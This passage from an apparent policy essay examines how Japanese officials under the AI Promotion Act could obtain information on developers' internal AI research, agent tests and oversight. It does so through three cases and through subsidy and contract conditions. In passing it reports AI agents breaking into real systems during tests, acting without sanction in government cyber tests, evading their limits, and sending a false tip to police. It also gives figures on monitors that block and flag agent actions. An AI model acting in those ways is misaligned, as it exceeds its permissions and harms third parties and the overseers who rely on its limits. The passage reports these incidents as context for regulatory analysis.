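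Officials investigating the Tokyo case would want the transcripts, a list of the affected sites and an account of what the agent could reach. The developer could refuse to provide any of it. It might have a legitimate reason to withhold some details. Anthropic, for example, left out the names of affected organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. But those are reasons not to publish the names, and they apply much less to a confidential report to a government office, which the Hiroshima Process code already encourages.

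The draft would change less than one might expect. Its duty to report without being asked covers only grave harm that has occurred, so a developer would not have to report any of the four behaviours if their effects were as slight as Anthropic found. The cybersecurity incidents come closer to being covered, and officials could argue that an agent that can break into real systems *might* cause grave harm. They would also have to show that the developer was a provider and that a provider's duties extended to tests. On the narrow reading, those duties do not cover tests, because a test is not a service. On the broad reading, officials could demand the transcripts if they had heard of the incident.

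Government testing can go wrong in the same way. Anthropic mentions that Britain's AI Security Institute reported unsanctioned behaviour by an agent based on Claude Mythos 5 in the institute's own cyber tests. If Japan AISI gets the test facility and larger role the government plans for it, the government will also need a rule for incidents on its own premises.

### Case three: a foreign developer's research abroad

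In the third case, a foreign company sells a chatbot in Japan and has a Tokyo office for sales and policy work. At its laboratory abroad, an unreleased model does a growing share of the research on the next model. No Japanese customer can use the unreleased model, and nobody in the Tokyo office works on it.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public track how much AI research AI does itself, how well people oversee the agents, and how a company divides its computing power. Anthropic also published its own figures, which IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) summarised. In August 2026, Claude led about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of the work, and none of the work Anthropic measured ran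 without people.

Anthropic produced these figures by sorting about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages, into a tree of 542 entries. Claude then examined how staff carried out each kind of task, and separate copies of Claude rated each kind on a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI. At the scale's second-highest level, the AI does most of a task from a general instruction and people only supervise.

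The figures on oversight are more directly useful to a regulator. According to IT之家, a system that checks agents' actions before they happen blocked about 0.002 percent of more than a billion decisions in August, or over 20,000 actions. Another system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people look at the 50 or so with the highest priority.

These numbers would let a Japanese official ask much better questions than a general worry about automated research would. The official could ask what the 20,000 actions were, who chooses the 50 transcripts, and how often the people reading them find something serious. The official could also ask how far human raters agree with Claude's ratings, since a model judged how much of the work models lead. And 26 percent of tasks need not mean 26 percent of progress, because some tasks matter far more than others.

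The Act allows officials to put these questions to a foreign company. Article 16 covers trends abroad, so research in California is within its scope. The company is an operator because it offers AI services in Japan, and officials can send the letter to its Tokyo office. But the office could reply that it doesn't have the information, and its parent could decline to provide it, without any consequence under the Act.

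A company might refuse even if it has been fairly open with others. Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. But Anthropic used its right to redact the published report to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

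METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they relied on redacted evidence. Japanese officials who read the report learn that research is speeding up, but don't see most of the evidence that persuaded METR. The redacted evidence would not have answered every question, since METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions would be a bigger problem for Japan than for METR. METI helps fund Sakana AI's models, and Sakana AI is trying to automate the same kind of research. If METI asked a foreign developer how its models had sped up its work, the developer could reasonably fear that the answer would help a company METI supports. A request from Japan AISI would raise the same concern as long as the institute is under METI. The government could reduce this problem by having a separate office receive the answers and barring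 that office from sharing them with the officials who award subsidies.

The draft would cover the company as a provider because people in Japan use its chatbot. But nobody in Japan uses the unreleased model, so the narrow reading excludes it. On the broad reading, officials could demand a report if the model might cause grave harm in Japan, for example because someone could steal it and use it for cyberattacks. Evidence that research has accelerated would probably not be enough by itself.

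The half-yearly report that Anthropic's Japanese arm proposed to the working group would suit this case better. It would add little work for Anthropic, which already publishes risk reports every three to six months under its own safety policy. Requiring the report would make more difference for a developer that publishes nothing about its internal work, because officials would otherwise have no figures.

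### The results side by side

| | One: Sakana AI's agent | Two: a test agent on an outside website | Three: research abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the company covered now? | Yes, under Articles 6 and 7 | Yes, under Articles 6 and 7 | Yes, through its services in Japan |
| Is the activity covered now? | Yes, by trend surveys and the business guidelines | Yes, and by case analysis if someone's rights were infringed | Yes, by surveys of trends abroad |
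| What would start an inquiry? | An official's decision | A complaint, or the developer's own disclosure | An official's decision, perhaps after reading published figures |
| What could officials ask? | What the agent can change and who approves it | What it did, where, and what it could reach | How much research the model leads and who oversees it |
| What could the company refuse? | Everything | Everything, unless police have a warrant | Everything |
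| Would officials know enough to ask? | About the laboratory, but not this agent | Usually only if the developer told them | Yes, if the developer publishes figures |
| Draft, narrow reading | Covers only the supplier of a rented model | Not covered | Not covered |
| Draft, broad reading | Report on demand if grave harm might occur | The same, and an automatic report if grave harm has occurred | The same, but hard to enforce abroad |

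The Act's wording does not exclude any of these cases, but officials would usually know too little to ask a precise question, and they could not insist on an answer. The draft would let them insist, but on the narrow reading only where the company has customers for the model, and in these cases, by definition, it has none.

Much of what officials could know also comes from companies that chose to publish. Under a system that relies on officials' suspicion, Anthropic and Sakana AI would receive the most detailed questions because they have disclosed the most, while a more secretive rival might receive none. This is unfair to companies that publish, and it gives others a reason to disclose less. Regular reports from every designated company would avoid the problem, as long as they covered in-house models.

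### Subsidies, contracts and reputation

The government can ask for reports without waiting for a bill, because it funds some AI companies and buys from others. It can write conditions into a contract, and a company that signs the contract must keep them.

The Act encourages the spending but attaches no safety conditions to it. Article 10 directs the government to take financial measures to promote AI. Article 12 directs it to expand large computing facilities and datasets and make them "widely available" (Japanese Law Translation's wording) to institutes and operators. Neither article requires a company that benefits to report on its research, though neither prevents the government from asking for this in return.

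Under GENIAC, a programme that began in 2024, METI and NEDO help developers pay for the computing they need to train foundation models. Sakana AI was among the first recipients. Japan's general law on subsidies lets a ministry demand reports from a recipient and inspect its books, which is more than the AI Promotion Act allows, but the purpose is to check that the recipient spends the money properly. An inspector could ask whether the company had used its subsidised computers for the agreed project. Checking whether an agent on those computers had evaded its limits would fall outside that purpose, unless the terms of the grant made it part of the project.

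It is unclear whether GENIAC's terms require any reporting on the safety of internal work. If they don't, METI could add a requirement in the next round. Recipients might have to state twice a year whether they use unreleased models or agents for AI research, how much of that research the systems lead, how they are supervised, and whether any have acted outside their limits. Anthropic's three measurements would be a reasonable template, although a start-up would need a much simpler version than a tree of 542 entries.

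Such a clause would do well on all four questions. It would name the company and could expressly include internal research. The report would be due on a fixed date, so officials would not need a tip-off, and a company that refused could lose the rest of its grant or its chance of another. The clause would be quicker to introduce than a statute. But the duty would probably end with the project, and a company could avoid reporting its riskiest work by doing it on computers it had paid for itself. To cover that work, METI would have to write the clause for the whole company, not only the subsidised model, and applicants would resist this.

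Procurement has a similar limit. Article 4(2) of the Act directs the government to use AI actively in its own administration, so ministries are becoming important customers. In 2025 the Digital Agency issued a guideline on how ministries should buy and use generative AI. A ministry buying a chatbot wants to know where its data goes and whether the answers are reliable. It has less reason to ask about a stronger model that the supplier keeps for its researchers, unless that model wrote much of the chatbot's code. Then the ministry could reasonably ask who checked the code, and would learn something about the supplier's internal work from the answer.

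Defence contracts could go further, because the customer may need to know how a system was made as well as how it performs. The Defence Ministry could ask Sakana Defense whether research agents had written any of the software it delivers and what those agents could access. Again, it is unclear whether any current contract requires the company to disclose this. Even if one does, the answers may be secret, and the ministry might be unable to share them with Japan AISI or the Cabinet Office, which is responsible for AI policy.

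Officials can also appeal to a company's reputation, but for internal research this tends to discourage disclosure. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false tip and announced a report on it, which put its name in the headlines. A developer that found a similar tip in its records and kept quiet would have had no bad press. Reputation pressures companies once an incident is public. Before that, it mainly gives them a reason not to look too hard for incidents, unless investors and customers come to treat regular disclosure as a sign of competence and silence as a warning.

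An obvious objection is that the government has little hold over a company that doesn't need its money. A large foreign developer can train its models without GENIAC, and can turn down Japanese government contracts rather than accept a clause covering its internal research. The conditions would therefore bind mostly small domestic companies, which the subsidies are meant to help.

That is not a good reason to leave the conditions out of GENIAC, since Sakana AI is one of the companies that officials most need to understand, and it is fair to ask for information in exchange for public money. With foreign developers, though, the government can be the one that depends on the company. The Japanese government and some banks already use Anthropic's Mythos, and Anthropic decides who gets access to it. Officials who need the model to defend Japanese networks will find it hard to threaten Anthropic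 with the loss of a contract.
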